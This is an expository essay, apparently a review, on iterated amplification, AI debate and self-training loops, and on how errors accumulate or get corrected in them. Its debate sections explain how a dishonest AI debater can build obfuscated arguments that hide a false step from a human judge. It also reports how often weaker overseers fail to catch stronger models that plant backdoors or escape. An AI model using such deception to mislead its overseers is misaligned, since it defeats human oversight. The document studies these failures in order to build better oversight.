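The experiment had several safeguards against error, most of which didn't involve selection. The overseer consulted a version of the student whose parameters were averaged over roughly the last 1,000 batches of training. Early tests suggested that this made training more stable. Averaging evens out short-lived fluctuations, but it doesn't compare versions or discard the worse ones. It also can't remove a mistake that persists through all 1,000 batches, a span of at most 1% of a training run.

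The 85% rule was a test, but it only determined when the puzzles got bigger. It also measured agreement with the overseer, so a student that had learned the overseer's mistakes could have passed it.

The overseer could also answer "?" when the replies it received were inconsistent or inconclusive. In the shortest-path task, it asks the student for the first point on the route and looks up whether a link leads there. If there is no link, it returns "?" and no distance. This outside test prevents one kind of wrong answer from becoming a training target, but it doesn't supply the right one. (Christiano and colleagues left "?" answers out of the 85% calculation because they are easy to predict.)

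The shortest-path task does include selection among answers. The overseer compares two candidates for the first point on a route and keeps the one the student rates as nearer to the destination. The first candidate comes from the student. The second is equally likely to come from the student or to be a random neighbour of the starting point.

A simple case shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose two links leave the starting point, one leading to a better point and one to a worse one. Let $p$ be the chance that the student proposes the better point. The second candidate is the better point with probability $p/2 + 1/4$, and the overseer returns the worse point only if both candidates are the worse one. If the distance estimates are right and the student learns to reproduce the mix of answers it sees, then after one round

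$$p_{\text{next}} = 1 - (1-p)\left(\tfrac34 - \tfrac p2\right).$$

A student that never proposes the better point at first will propose it 25% of the time after one round, and 53%, 77%, 92% and 98% of the time after the next four. Random neighbours supply the variation, comparing distances selects the better candidate, and distillation trains the student to propose it. If both candidates always came from the student, the rate would stay at zero.

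This comes close to evolution, except that the variants are answers, ranked by the student's own distance estimates. The overseer looks up whether a link leads straight to the destination, in which case the distance is 1, and builds longer distances from shorter ones. In the long run, the network's actual links therefore determine which candidate wins, but early in training a bad estimate could easily favour the wrong one.

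In permutation powering, sequential assignments and wildcard search, by contrast, the overseer asks for each piece once and combines the pieces by a fixed rule. No part of the system ranks alternative answers or chooses between models, yet errors fall. Arthur would still count the gradient descent as selection. The results on these three tasks are good evidence that amplification and distillation can correct a student's errors without choosing among its outputs.

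These experiments are weaker evidence about where a standard of correctness can come from. OpenAI contrasts amplification with the method behind AlphaGo Zero, saying that amplification "builds up a training signal from scratch". But in these experiments, amplification started with perfect lookups and a correct program for splitting questions. Together these determine the answer to every question, just as the rules of Go determine the winner of a game, although nobody had to work out the answers beforehand. A human overseer could get both the facts and the splitting wrong.

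### An overseer that fails on purpose

*Announcing the Farlamp project* describes a plan by Richard Möhn, an independent researcher in Japan, to switch the 2018 system from supervised to reinforcement learning, make the overseer fail, and see how the overall failure rate changes. ("Farlamp" stands for failures in RL-based amplification.) Möhn wanted to know whether IDA always needs a separate step, such as Christiano's voting scheme, to keep failures down, or whether training alone is sometimes enough. Christiano funded the work.

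Möhn's first experiments, reported in 2020, used the supervised version with a tiny model on easy tasks. Encouragingly, the student learned to be more reliable than the overseer training it. This student appears to be the version with averaged parameters, which the overseer also consults.

In the 2018 experiments, the student was always less accurate than its overseer. The two results are compatible. When nearly all the targets are correct, a student that disagrees with them is usually wrong. When the overseer fails at random, some targets are wrong in ways no student could predict, and a student that has learned the general rule will disagree with exactly those targets.

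The effect could matter a lot over several levels. Suppose the overseer gives a random wrong answer 10% of the time, on top of any mistakes it gets from the student. A student that reproduces this mix of right and wrong answers is right 90% of the time at level 1. At level 2, two student answers and the overseer's own step all have to be right, so accuracy falls to $0.9^3$, or 73%. It is 48% at level 3, 21% at level 4 and 4% at level 5. A student that always gives the answer it assigns the highest probability can do far better. The right answer remains by far the most common among the overseer's answers, so an ideal student would be right every time. The overseer would then fail 10% of the time at every level, and its errors would not accumulate.

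The rates in this example are invented, and a real student would fall somewhere in between. It rarely gets the same shuffle twice, so it has to find the rule that fits most of its examples instead of taking the majority answer to each question. Finding that rule takes more data when more of the examples are wrong.

Suppose instead that the overseer's failures follow a pattern, and it always forgets the extra shuffle when the number is odd. Asked about 3 shuffles, it gives the result for 2. Asked about 7, it doubles its answer for 3 and gives the result for 4. By 63 shuffles, it gives the result for 32. Because the mistake is regular, the student can learn it exactly, and every copy will agree with every other. None of the 2018 safeguards would catch it, because the lookups would all be correct, no reply would be inconsistent, and the student would easily pass the 85% test.

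Möhn's result is therefore encouraging about random failures, but it isn't evidence about systematic ones. People make both kinds of error. Someone who misreads a number when tired may well get it right the next day, but someone with a mistaken belief about economics will probably apply it to every question about transport policy.

Möhn wrote that the small scale of the experiments allowed quick runs on an ordinary computer but yielded few insights. Apart from the result about reliability, the findings either confirmed how Möhn already thought the code behaved or were useless because of mistakes in the experiments. Möhn still thought it was worth finding those mistakes before paying for larger runs.

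The larger runs were never carried out. In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), Möhn explains that Christiano's funding covered nine months between January 2019 and January 2020, and that two other funds then turned down applications for more. Möhn left the field in March 2020 without finishing the reinforcement-learning version, which would have tested Christiano's argument that occasional wrong rewards do less damage than occasional wrong answers to imitate.

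Other researchers can at least build on the same code. *Usable implementation of IDA available* announced a documented version that runs with little setup. It is based on the original by Christiano and Buck Shlegeris and on changes by William Saunders, who also added a logic task. Möhn reports that a tiny model gets close to 100% accuracy on permutation powering in about 4,000 training steps, whereas the 2018 runs took 100,000 to 200,000 batches. This is a partial replication at best, and no one seems to have published a rerun of all five tasks at full size or a larger test with an overseer that fails.

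## Questions answered in pieces: human teams, book summaries and debate

The 2018 puzzles came with exactly correct rules for splitting them, but nobody has such a rule for debugging a program, summarising a novel or checking a physicist's argument. People can still split these tasks, but someone working on one piece may lack information they could get only from seeing the whole.

### Ten minutes per programmer

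From September to November 2018, programmers took part in a relay organised with help from Ought, a research organisation that studied how to split up thinking. Each player spent ten minutes on a puzzle from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing code. The player then passed the code and a shared document of notes to someone who hadn't seen the earlier work. Goldhaber and Evans report in *solving math problems by relay* that 103 programmers volunteered, started 40 puzzles and solved four.

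The players spent 48 hours in total. One of them working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle, so even at 90 minutes each, 48 hours would have been enough for 32 puzzles. Goldhaber and Evans draw little from this comparison, because the players were new to the format and only 25 of the puzzles had chains of more than five people.

The longest chain had 41 players. They made substantial progress, but one line of their code mishandled the first digit of a number, and the bug was still there when the last player finished. Project Euler's automatic checker gave the players an outside test of their answers, but it couldn't show which line to change.

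One participant recalled making the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which took ten minutes and required no understanding of the rest of the puzzle. Finding a bug often required understanding both the puzzle and the code, and in a few cases ten minutes was barely enough to read the notes. Writing new parts was therefore fairly easy to divide among players, but correcting old ones wasn't, which is the opposite of what IDA needs. A language model reads much faster than a person, though, so it would be less limited.

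### One step of an argument at a time

Ought later tried splitting up the work of checking answers instead of the work of finding them. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) describes an experiment with film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and backed each subclaim with quotations. A second expert added quotations against the subclaims. Each judge saw a single step, such as one subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

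The analysis covered 49 of these arguments and 2,722 judgments. With the most favourable settings, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, so it was right 69% of the time. Judges did nearly as well when they saw quotations but no subclaims, at 65%, and were right 55% of the time when they saw the claim alone. Ought chose these settings after seeing the data, and accuracy with subclaims fell to between 55% and 59% under two other reasonable choices.

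Judges tended to believe what they read, and on most steps their average estimate was above 50%, even when the expert knew the claim was false. Adding more judges and averaging their estimates would therefore have made Ought more certain of the wrong answer. The best setting used something close to the lowest estimate for each step, so the most sceptical judge could almost veto it.

Ought also examined nine false claims that passed under a less favourable setting. In eight of them, the judges hadn't noticed that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", which sounds like teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature adults. Hints about their age were scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and the second expert had only 200 characters to reply. The judges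 share this error because they all see the same misleading quotations, and the information that would correct it was lost when Ought split up the task.

### Summaries of summaries

OpenAI tried a similar kind of splitting with the language model GPT-3, which could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, far less than a novel. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, had the model summarise short passages, then batches of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. Books of several hundred thousand words took up to three rounds of summarising summaries.

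The same model wrote the summaries at every level. It first learned to imitate summaries that people had written. Then people compared pairs of its summaries, a second model learned to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning trained the summariser to write summaries that the second model predicted people would prefer. This is selection among outputs by human judgment. People judged each summary only against the text the model had been given, so at the higher levels they read summaries instead of the book. Having people read whole books would have made each training example more than 50 times as expensive.

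Wu and colleagues tested their models on 40 popular books published in 2020, which the models couldn't have seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the models' summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and more than 15% got a 5, but on average they were much worse than the human ones. The model's book summaries also scored lower than its work on any individual step, which the researchers attribute to errors building up from level to level.

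One such error came from a passage in *Pride and Prejudice* where a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. Anyone checking the next level of summary would have approved it, because the proposal was also in the input. Other failures involved no false statement. If resentment builds up through dozens of details, each too minor for a chapter summary, the book summary will miss a major theme even if every chapter summary is good.

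More training at the upper levels didn't fix this. A model trained only to summarize a book's opening passages, usually 10 to 13 of them, and to combine those summaries into one did about as well as models trained on all levels. The last model trained on all levels was noticeably worse than the one before it. But extra training on the original passages generally improved the summaries one level up. Ratings from people who had read the books could have revealed errors like the marriage proposal, but the researchers used them only for evaluation.

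Current models can read a whole novel at once, so novels no longer require this method. The problem remains for anything too large for one model to read, which is the kind of task IDA is meant for. Wu and colleagues also did not distill the process into a single model that maps a book to its summary, so the experiment shows how errors pass from lower levels to higher ones but not how they would carry over from one trained model to the next.

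### Knowledge that doesn't fit into the pieces

Some of what gets lost may be knowledge that people can't put into words. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written extensively about Christiano's plans, raised this objection to schemes such as meta-execution, in which no copy sees a whole input. A good translator knows far more about two languages than they could write down, and much of that knowledge comes to mind only when they read a whole sentence in context. A translator who sees one word at a time can't use that knowledge, so a model trained on their answers can't learn it.

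Dai thought this was also true of understanding requests and judging what would be helpful. An overseer working in small pieces would take language too literally and often wouldn't notice that a sentence was ambiguous. If a user asked such a system for money, it might hack into a bank without realising that the user would object.

Christiano accepted that splitting tasks loses some abilities, but proposed doing it anyway and letting the system relearn them from outside sources, such as books and conversations with people. Dai replied that ordinary machine learning could do that without amplification. He added that learning from people would bring back the original problem, since large inputs might manipulate them and small ones wouldn't draw out what they know. Christiano saw the bank example as a lack of competence that a reasonably able system could probably avoid. He cared more about whether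 the system would keep accepting correction while it learned.

Language models weaken Dai's argument in one respect. A model trained on large amounts of text has already learned much of what a translator can't explain, so the overseer doesn't have to supply it. But that knowledge comes from the original training, and an overseer who works on small pieces of a task can't easily check it.

### A flaw that nobody can find

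In all these cases, someone who saw the whole could have pointed to the mistake. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described a worse problem in *Debate update*. They were testing AI debate, in which two copies of a model defend different answers before a human judge. In their tests, people played the debaters. A debater splits an answer into smaller claims, the debaters pick one to dispute, and they repeat this until the judge can settle the disputed claim directly. The judge therefore sees only one path through what may be an enormous argument.

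Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an *obfuscated argument*. Both debaters know that its conclusion is false, but neither can find the false step. Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime. A dishonest debater can claim that it is, and argue that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably identify a false claim each time the range was split further could factor the number.

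An invented case shows why this is hard to correct. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them is false, and nobody knows which. Any given step is then 99.9% likely to be right. A judge with time to check 20 steps at random will find the flaw only 2% of the time. A sound argument would pass every check, so a judge who starts out 50% confident that the argument is sound and finds no flaw should end up only 50.5% confident.

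Asking a hundred copies of the model about every step doesn't help. Each copy rates each step as very probably right, so every step passes unanimously, but the conclusion is false. No copy has made a mistake that another could correct, since 99.9% is the right estimate given the information they have. The copies could divide up the checking and go through all 1,000 steps, but the work grows with the length of the argument, and an argument that splits in two 30 times has about a billion smallest steps.

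The debaters can't always write everything out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI's own route to an answer can be short while the version a person could check is too long for the AI to produce.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect the RSA example to fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is hard and that failing to find a factor therefore proves little. They were more worried about physics, because they thought a debater could build an obfuscated argument that looked like an honest one for every physics question they had been studying. The debater picks a claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it's wrong, argues that this claim supports the answer, and repeats. After enough rounds, the debater has many false claims to build on, without needing to know which ones.

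A dishonest debater can attack an honest argument in the same way. Two honest physics arguments each had around 30 claims when less than half written out. The largest disagreement on any of the smallest claims was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. That gap matters because 30 independent claims that are each 96% likely to be true have only a 29% chance of all being true. To side with the honest debater, a judge would often have to be at least 99% sure of a single claim, which is probably too much to ask.

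Barnes and Christiano thought the problem could also limit IDA. Even if no one is dishonest, an overseer might split a question into parts that the model can't answer reliably and get a wrong result that looks right. They concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for flaws or would still hold with many flaws in it. If 100 of the 1,000 steps had to be false before the conclusion failed, 20 random checks would find at least one false step 88% of the time.

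### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that an honest debater no longer has to find the flaw. One player, the prover, gives an answer and defends it. The other, the estimator, only gives probabilities. Each round has four steps:

1. The prover splits the current claim into subclaims.
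2. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
3. The prover picks one subclaim to examine next.
4. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for that subclaim is too high or too low.

In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim. If the prover is right about the direction of an error, it wins an amount proportional to the size of the error. If it is wrong, it loses by the same rule. Earlier rounds work the same way, except that they compare the estimator's probability for a claim with what its later answers imply about that claim.

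Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither player knows which. The estimator can say that one is certainly false and that each of the ten is equally likely to be the one. Each subclaim then has a 90% chance of being true, while the claim as a whole has none. If the prover picks a subclaim at random and says that 90% is too low, the prover gains 0.1 when it turns out to be true and loses 0.9 when it turns out to be false. The average gain is

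$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

The prover can't profit from a flaw that neither player can find, so obfuscation stops paying.

Unfortunately, a dishonest estimator could give the same probabilities for ten true subclaims. It would reject a true conclusion while being off by only 0.1 on each part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that an honest prover can find a *stable* way to split the question. If each subclaim's answer has at most a chance $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion must satisfy

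$$P(\text{conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\epsilon$$

for some fairly small number $\rho$. An argument that needs all ten subclaims has a $\rho$ of 10, since an error of 0.1 on each can be enough to overturn it. Their example of a more stable claim is that most studies of a drug show that it works. If two thirds of the studies do, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so $\rho$ is 4.

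With a debate that can go $d$ levels deep, they prove two things. An honest prover with a stable argument can expect to earn at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ against any estimator. And for every prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that holds the prover's average earnings to

$$\frac{P(\text{prover's answer is correct})}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ can be as small as desired if the estimator uses more computation. The second result doesn't require stability. Unstable arguments therefore make the method reject some true answers, but they don't let a prover profit from false ones.

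Stability also reduces the number of debates needed for training. With ten subclaims at each of three levels, an opponent who picks subclaims at random needs about 1,000 debates to find a single flaw. With a $\rho$ of 4, the number is on the order of $4^3$, or 64.

The assumptions are demanding. The honest prover must know the right answer to every subclaim in its argument, and the human must judge the smallest claims correctly. If the human would misread "rich kids" in the same way as Ought's judges, the protocol would reward the misreading. The estimator's computation is also proportional to $q \cdot 2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims. That factor is 128 for two subclaims and more than ten billion for ten. And the proof shows only that a good estimator exists. Its construction uses the true answers at every step, so nobody can run it, and ordinary training would have to find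 such an estimator some other way. (An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. The July 2026 revision corrects it.)

Mathematical proofs are a poor fit for debate, because one false step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence and leaving mathematical subclaims to the proof checker Lean, which would bring back an outside test where debate is weakest.

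### Chains of weaker overseers

IDA and debate are of little use unless a weaker overseer can keep a stronger model in check. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often this works. They had language models play four games in which one model tried to misbehave and another tried to stop it, then fitted curves relating skill at each game to general ability. They measured ability in Elo points, so a player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about 9% of the time.

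When the model under oversight was 400 points stronger in general ability, the estimated success rates were:

| Game | Overseer's success rate |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the culprit in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Spotting a backdoor in a program | 10.0% |
| Preventing an escape in a simulated AI company | 9.4% |

The debate figure looks much better than it is, because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time. All four rates fall further as the gap widens.

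These figures already assume the best number of steps. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees one slightly stronger than itself, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next, as in successive rounds of IDA. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. If the gap in general ability is $\Delta$, the chain has $n$ steps, and the game favours the overseer by $a$ points when both players are equally able, the formula of Engels and colleagues gives

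$$P(\text{all steps succeed}) = \left(\frac{1}{1+10^{(\Delta/n\,-\,a)/400}}\right)^{n}$$

in the simplest case, where general ability adds equally to both players' skill. For a gap of 800 points, it works out as follows:

| Steps | No advantage | 400-point advantage | 800-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% | 83% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% | 88% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 27% | 87% |

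Splitting the gap into steps helps only if checking is easier than deceiving. Otherwise, a chain of overseers does worse than a single overseer facing the full gap. Even when checking is easier, using too many steps makes oversight worse.

The success rates come from models that were available in early 2025 and were told to play a part, so they are weak evidence of how today's models would behave if they were really trying to deceive someone. The formula also treats the steps as independent, and real chains could do better or worse than it predicts. Overseers with the same blind spot would tend to fail together, which would leave more chains with no failures. But a model that was only partly corrected would probably oversee the next one less well.

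## Arithmetic and mazes learned from a model's own answers

A model that has learned to add numbers of up to 16 digits may also get most 17-digit sums right, without anyone splitting them into parts. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) built a training loop on this in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*. The model answers problems slightly harder than any it has trained on, the researchers train it on those answers, and the next round uses even harder problems. As in IDA, each model learns from its predecessor's answers. But the loop has no amplification step, because each answer comes from a single call, and the model improves only because it generalises a little beyond its training data.

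### One digit at a time

Lee and colleagues trained a small transformer with 14 million parameters from scratch for each task. For addition, they began with 2 million correct examples of up to 16 digits. In each round, the model answered 50,000 new problems, one digit longer than the last batch, and the researchers trained it further on everything collected so far. About half of the training examples in each round came from the newest batch, and the rest came from earlier batches and the original correct data.

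Each number in these sums was written with its digits reversed, so 85 + 68 = 153 becomes 58 + 86 = 351. This makes addition much easier for a model that writes from left to right, because each digit of the answer depends only on two digits and a carry. In the usual order, the first digit of the answer can depend on carries from all the others.

The model reached near-perfect accuracy on reversed sums of more than 100 digits with no filtering of its answers. Models that started with strings of up to 10 characters learned in about 100 rounds to copy or reverse strings of over 120 characters.

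When a model gets a 17-digit sum wrong, training on that answer can't correct it, but it does give the model practice with longer numbers, which helps at 18 digits. To check that the model had learned to carry, Lee and colleagues tested sums in which a carry passes through many digits in a row, which random problems rarely contain. After ten rounds, a model that had started with 10-digit sums was nearly perfect on sums written with their digits reversed and containing 20 carries in a row. A model trained on sums in the usual order got 80% of such cases right.

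### Error avalanches

Without filtering, training on the model's own answers failed on the harder tasks. For multiplication, the model wrote out the intermediate steps before the answer. The mazes were loop-free networks of numbered points, and the model had to list the points on the route between two of them.

| Task | Original correct data | Without filtering | With filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
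| Addition, usual order | Up to 10 digits | Collapsed after a few rounds | Over 98% accuracy up to 70 digits |
| Multiplication | Up to 5 × 5 digits | 13.7% on 6 × 6 digits after 7 rounds | Near-perfect up to 9 × 9 digits after 31 rounds |
| Mazes, longer routes | Up to 9 steps | Collapsed | Continued up to 30 steps |
| Mazes, more points | Up to 30 points | Declined gradually | Over 99.7% of training answers correct |

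Lee and colleagues call this kind of failure an *error avalanche*. Training on its own wrong answers makes the model worse at the next level of difficulty, so the next batch contains more wrong answers. Zhang and Parkes (2023), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator*, used nearly the same term for an earlier experiment with addition. In the addition runs, accuracy on sums one digit longer was usually lower than the accuracy of the answers the model had just trained on.

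Generating more answers doesn't help if too many of them are wrong. Lee and colleagues trained ten models on reversed sums of up to 10 digits, then on their own answers to 11-digit sums, varying the number of answers from 10,000 to a million. Models that started below 98% accuracy at 11 digits got worse as the number of answers grew. In multiplication, a single model trained on five times the usual amount of its own data did worse than one trained on the usual amount.

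The loop also keeps its old mistakes. The 2018 amplification system soon replaced old answers with new ones, but Lee and colleagues kept the model's first answers to every batch. One model's accuracy on the 19-digit sums it had got wrong fell as training continued, so repetition was reinforcing the errors. The model could still do well on longer sums, apparently because it learned the wrong answers as isolated exceptions to the rule.

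### Random and systematic wrong answers

To find out how many errors it takes to start an avalanche, Lee and colleagues inserted wrong answers on purpose. They did this only for reversed addition, so the tolerance of the other tasks is unknown. First they looked at the model's natural mistakes. Wrong digits were usually off by one, and missing digits were mostly near the end of the answer. They then corrupted the training answers after round 5 or round 20 in four ways:

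- replacing the answer with a random number of the same length
- changing the last three digits by one
- deleting one to three of the last three digits
- changing digits and then deleting some.

After five more rounds, the model had withstood each kind of error up to some level but collapsed above that level. It tolerated more errors at round 20 than at round 5. Errors that imitated the model's own mistakes did more damage than random numbers.

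In another test, they took a model that had reached 18 digits and replaced a share of the correct 19-digit answers with random numbers. The model still performed well when 80% of the 19-digit answers were random. It was also training on its earlier data, most of it correct, so the overall share of wrong answers was lower. If the 19-digit sums made up half of the training examples, as in an ordinary round, about 40% of all examples were wrong.

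Models trained on self-generated answers did worse than models trained on randomly corrupted answers of similar accuracy, which is the most useful comparison for IDA. This fits the small Farlamp experiments, in which a student overcame its overseer's random failures. It also adds evidence that systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones at the same error rate, because a student can learn them as part of the rule.

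### Discarding suspect answers

Lee and colleagues used two filters that don't need the correct answers. The first removes answers that are shorter than the longest one in the batch by more than a set amount, because wrong answers to harder problems tend to leave out digits or steps. The limit was two characters for addition and ten for multiplication.

The second filter is a vote among separately trained models. Asking one model repeatedly would have been useless, because these models always wrote the character they rated most probable and so gave the same answer every time. For multiplication, the researchers trained five models from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four gave it. After training on products of up to 5 × 5 digits, the models averaged 31% accuracy on 5 × 6 digits, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct.

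The vote must have discarded most of the questions. A correct answer passes only if at least four of the five models give it. Since the models' average accuracy was 31%, this can happen on at most 0.31/0.8, or 39%, of questions. Adding the questions where a wrong answer passed, the total kept was no more than about 42%.

The remaining 6.7% are probably almost all shared errors, because models that err independently would rarely produce the same wrong 10- or 11-digit product. Even in runs with voting, most wrong answers to multiplication problems were too short, often because a step was missing. The length filter can catch some of these, which helps explain why the two filters worked best together.

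The five models did worse on harder problems when they all trained on one shared set of self-generated answers than when each trained on its own set. Whether they had started from the same initial training run made little difference. Using separate answer sets is similar to using von Neumann's scrambler, which kept errors in a circuit from reaching the same vote together.

For mazes, the researchers kept only routes on which three models agreed. They compared this with filtering by a program that checked whether each move followed a real link and whether the route ended at the right point. Filtering by agreement did about as well as filtering by the program. Checking the moves helped much more than checking only the end point.

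### What kind of selection this is

Agreement filtering is internal comparison because the vote uses no answer key. All five models continue to the next round however often the others outvote them, so the filtering does not involve the survival of whole models. The length filter is also internal comparison, although it relies on the researchers' knowledge that harder problems have longer answers. The only outside test is the program that checks maze routes.

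The vote can only remove training examples. If only one of the five models finds the right answer, the vote removes the question, so the next round of training is weighted towards questions that most of the models can already answer.

The original data is the most likely source of the rest of the correction. Its sums of up to 16 digits contain enough information to work out the rule for longer ones, and mixing them into every round makes it harder for a model to drift towards a different rule. Keeping real data is also known to protect against model collapse, the loss of quality or variety when models repeatedly train on earlier models' output. But Lee and colleagues kept the original data in all their runs, so their experiments don't show how much of the stability it provides.

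The schedule also supplies information, because someone has to know which problems are slightly harder, and the steps have to be small. Going straight from 5 × 5 to 6 × 6 digits worked poorly, so the researchers introduced 6 × 1, then 6 × 2, and so on. The models generalised further ahead as training went on, so a faster schedule could later add several sizes per round, and it reached 10 × 10 digits in 19 rounds instead of 41. But the researchers chose those sizes by checking the model's accuracy on test problems, which requires an answer key, even though they never used the key to label training examples. For most real tasks, nobody has such an exact measure of difficulty.

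### When such loops continue and when they stall

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* that a loop of this kind works in an idealised setting, where a one-layer transformer tracks an item through a series of permutations and writes down its position after each one. Each stage of training on the model's own answers can double the number of permutations it handles, up to the longest series the setting allows. But the model learns to apply a single permutation from correct examples, and later training leaves that part of the network fixed. Self-training only improves how well the model finds the relevant part of a longer input. The model's answers at each new length are almost always right, so the proof covers a case with very few errors to correct.

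The loop can stall once a model stops generalising to harder problems. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, trained models of the same size on sums of 3 to 7 digits in the usual order, then used the one-digit steps and length filter of Lee and colleagues. The models learned nine-digit sums in the first round and nothing longer in the next 15. From ten digits on, most answers were wrong but had the right length, so they passed the filter. Lee and colleagues had started with sums of up to ten digits, which may be why their models learned much longer sums.

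Shin and colleagues also tried splitting the problems, as in IDA. To label 1133 + 2244, their system has the model solve 11 + 22 and 33 + 44, then joins the answers, 33 and 77, into 3377. Starting from the same models, this method reached at least 97% accuracy at every length up to 23 digits in eight rounds. Splitting can therefore succeed where generalisation alone fails, at least when the researchers supply a good way to split.

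But their rule fails when a carry crosses between blocks. For 1160 + 2245, it joins 33 and 105 into 33105, when the answer is 3405. In the main experiment, the researchers discarded such problems, and average accuracy on 8 to 23 digits was 93.7%. When they kept them, 61% of the labels were wrong in the first round and 84% in the last, and average accuracy was 33.5%. Almost all of these errors came from the rule, so a more accurate model wouldn't have prevented them. This is an example of a systematic mistake by an overseer, and the researchers could remove it only because they knew where the rule failed.

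Correct labels can also leave gaps in what a model learns. In another task, the model had to find the longest run of a repeated digit in a string. Shin and colleagues built long strings by joining two shorter ones and discarded those in which a run crossed the join, so no label contained a longer run than the original training data did. Average accuracy on strings of 11 to 83 digits was 97.6%, but it was close to zero when a run across the middle was three digits longer than any run in either half.

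The earlier experiment by Zhang and Parkes combined splitting with internal comparison. Their model, with 582 million parameters, learned from correct examples of up to 6 digits. To label a longer sum, it removed up to five digits one at a time, guessed the full answer after each removal, and took a majority vote among the guesses. It also solved each problem in both orders and discarded it if $a+b$ and $b+a$ gave different answers. This check uses redundancy already present in the task, as does the rule that two cards can't end up in the same place. After 22 rounds the model could add 29-digit numbers with at least 98% accuracy, but accumulated errors then stopped its progress, and it got only 2% of 34-digit sums right.

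Wrong labels aren't the only reason that loops stall. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, analysed loops in which an outside verifier removes every wrong answer before training. Let $V_t$ be the share of questions the model answers correctly in round $t$, and $n$ the number of questions per round. Leaving out a small correction for sampling, their guarantee is

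$$V_{t+1} \ge 1 - \gamma - \frac{C}{\sqrt{n V_t}},$$

where $\gamma$ is a small share of unusually hard questions and $C$ is a constant. The product $nV_t$ is roughly the number of answers that pass the verifier. A better model gets more answers accepted and therefore has more to learn from in the next round, but the guarantee always levels off below $1-\gamma$. If too few answers pass, it no longer ensures any improvement.

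Liu and colleagues saw both outcomes with Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on school-level word problems. With 2,400 questions per round, its accuracy rose from 27.5% to 30.7% in three rounds. With 600 per round, its accuracy fell to 21.6% after the first round and recovered only to 23.5% by the third, although every answer in its training data had passed the verifier.

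## Models retrained on their own output, with and without a filter

Lee and colleagues gave their models harder problems every round, which let the models generalise beyond what they had already learned. If the problems stay the same and nobody combines several model calls into a better answer, only distillation is left, and each model learns to reproduce a sample of its predecessor's output. Nothing in this loop removes errors, and each round adds new ones because the sample is limited in size.

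### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

A Gaussian, or bell curve, is simple enough to work out by hand. It has two parameters, a mean and a variance $\sigma^2$. In each round, a program draws $n$ numbers from the current curve, calculates their mean and variance, and uses the results as the parameters of the next curve. The variance after round $t$ is

$$\sigma_t^2 = \sigma_{t-1}^2 \cdot \frac{\chi^2_{n-1}}{n-1},$$

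where $\chi^2_{n-1}$ is the sum of the squares of $n-1$ independent draws from a standard bell curve.

The random factor averages exactly 1, so the variance might seem safe. But the factors multiply from round to round, and a 50% rise followed by a 50% fall leaves only 75%. The logarithm of the factor averages about $-1/(n-1)$, so in a typical run

$$\sigma_t^2 \approx \sigma_0^2\, e^{-t/(n-1)}.$$

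With 101 samples a round, the typical variance falls to 37% of the original after 100 rounds and to less than 0.005% after 1,000. With 11 samples, the same decline takes about a tenth as many rounds. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that the variance goes to zero with probability 1 for any fixed sample size of at least three.

The mean also moves randomly by about $\sigma/\sqrt n$ each round, and nothing pulls it back toward its original value. In a typical run, it stops wherever it is when the variance has almost vanished.

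Larger samples slow the shrinkage. A round that draws $n$ numbers lowers the logarithm of the variance by about $1/n$, so the variance avoids collapse only if these fractions add up to a finite total over all rounds. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that this requires the samples to grow faster than linearly. In practice, linear growth is enough. If the program draws 100 numbers in the first round, 200 in the second, 300 in the third and so on, the typical variance takes about $10^{30}$ rounds to halve.

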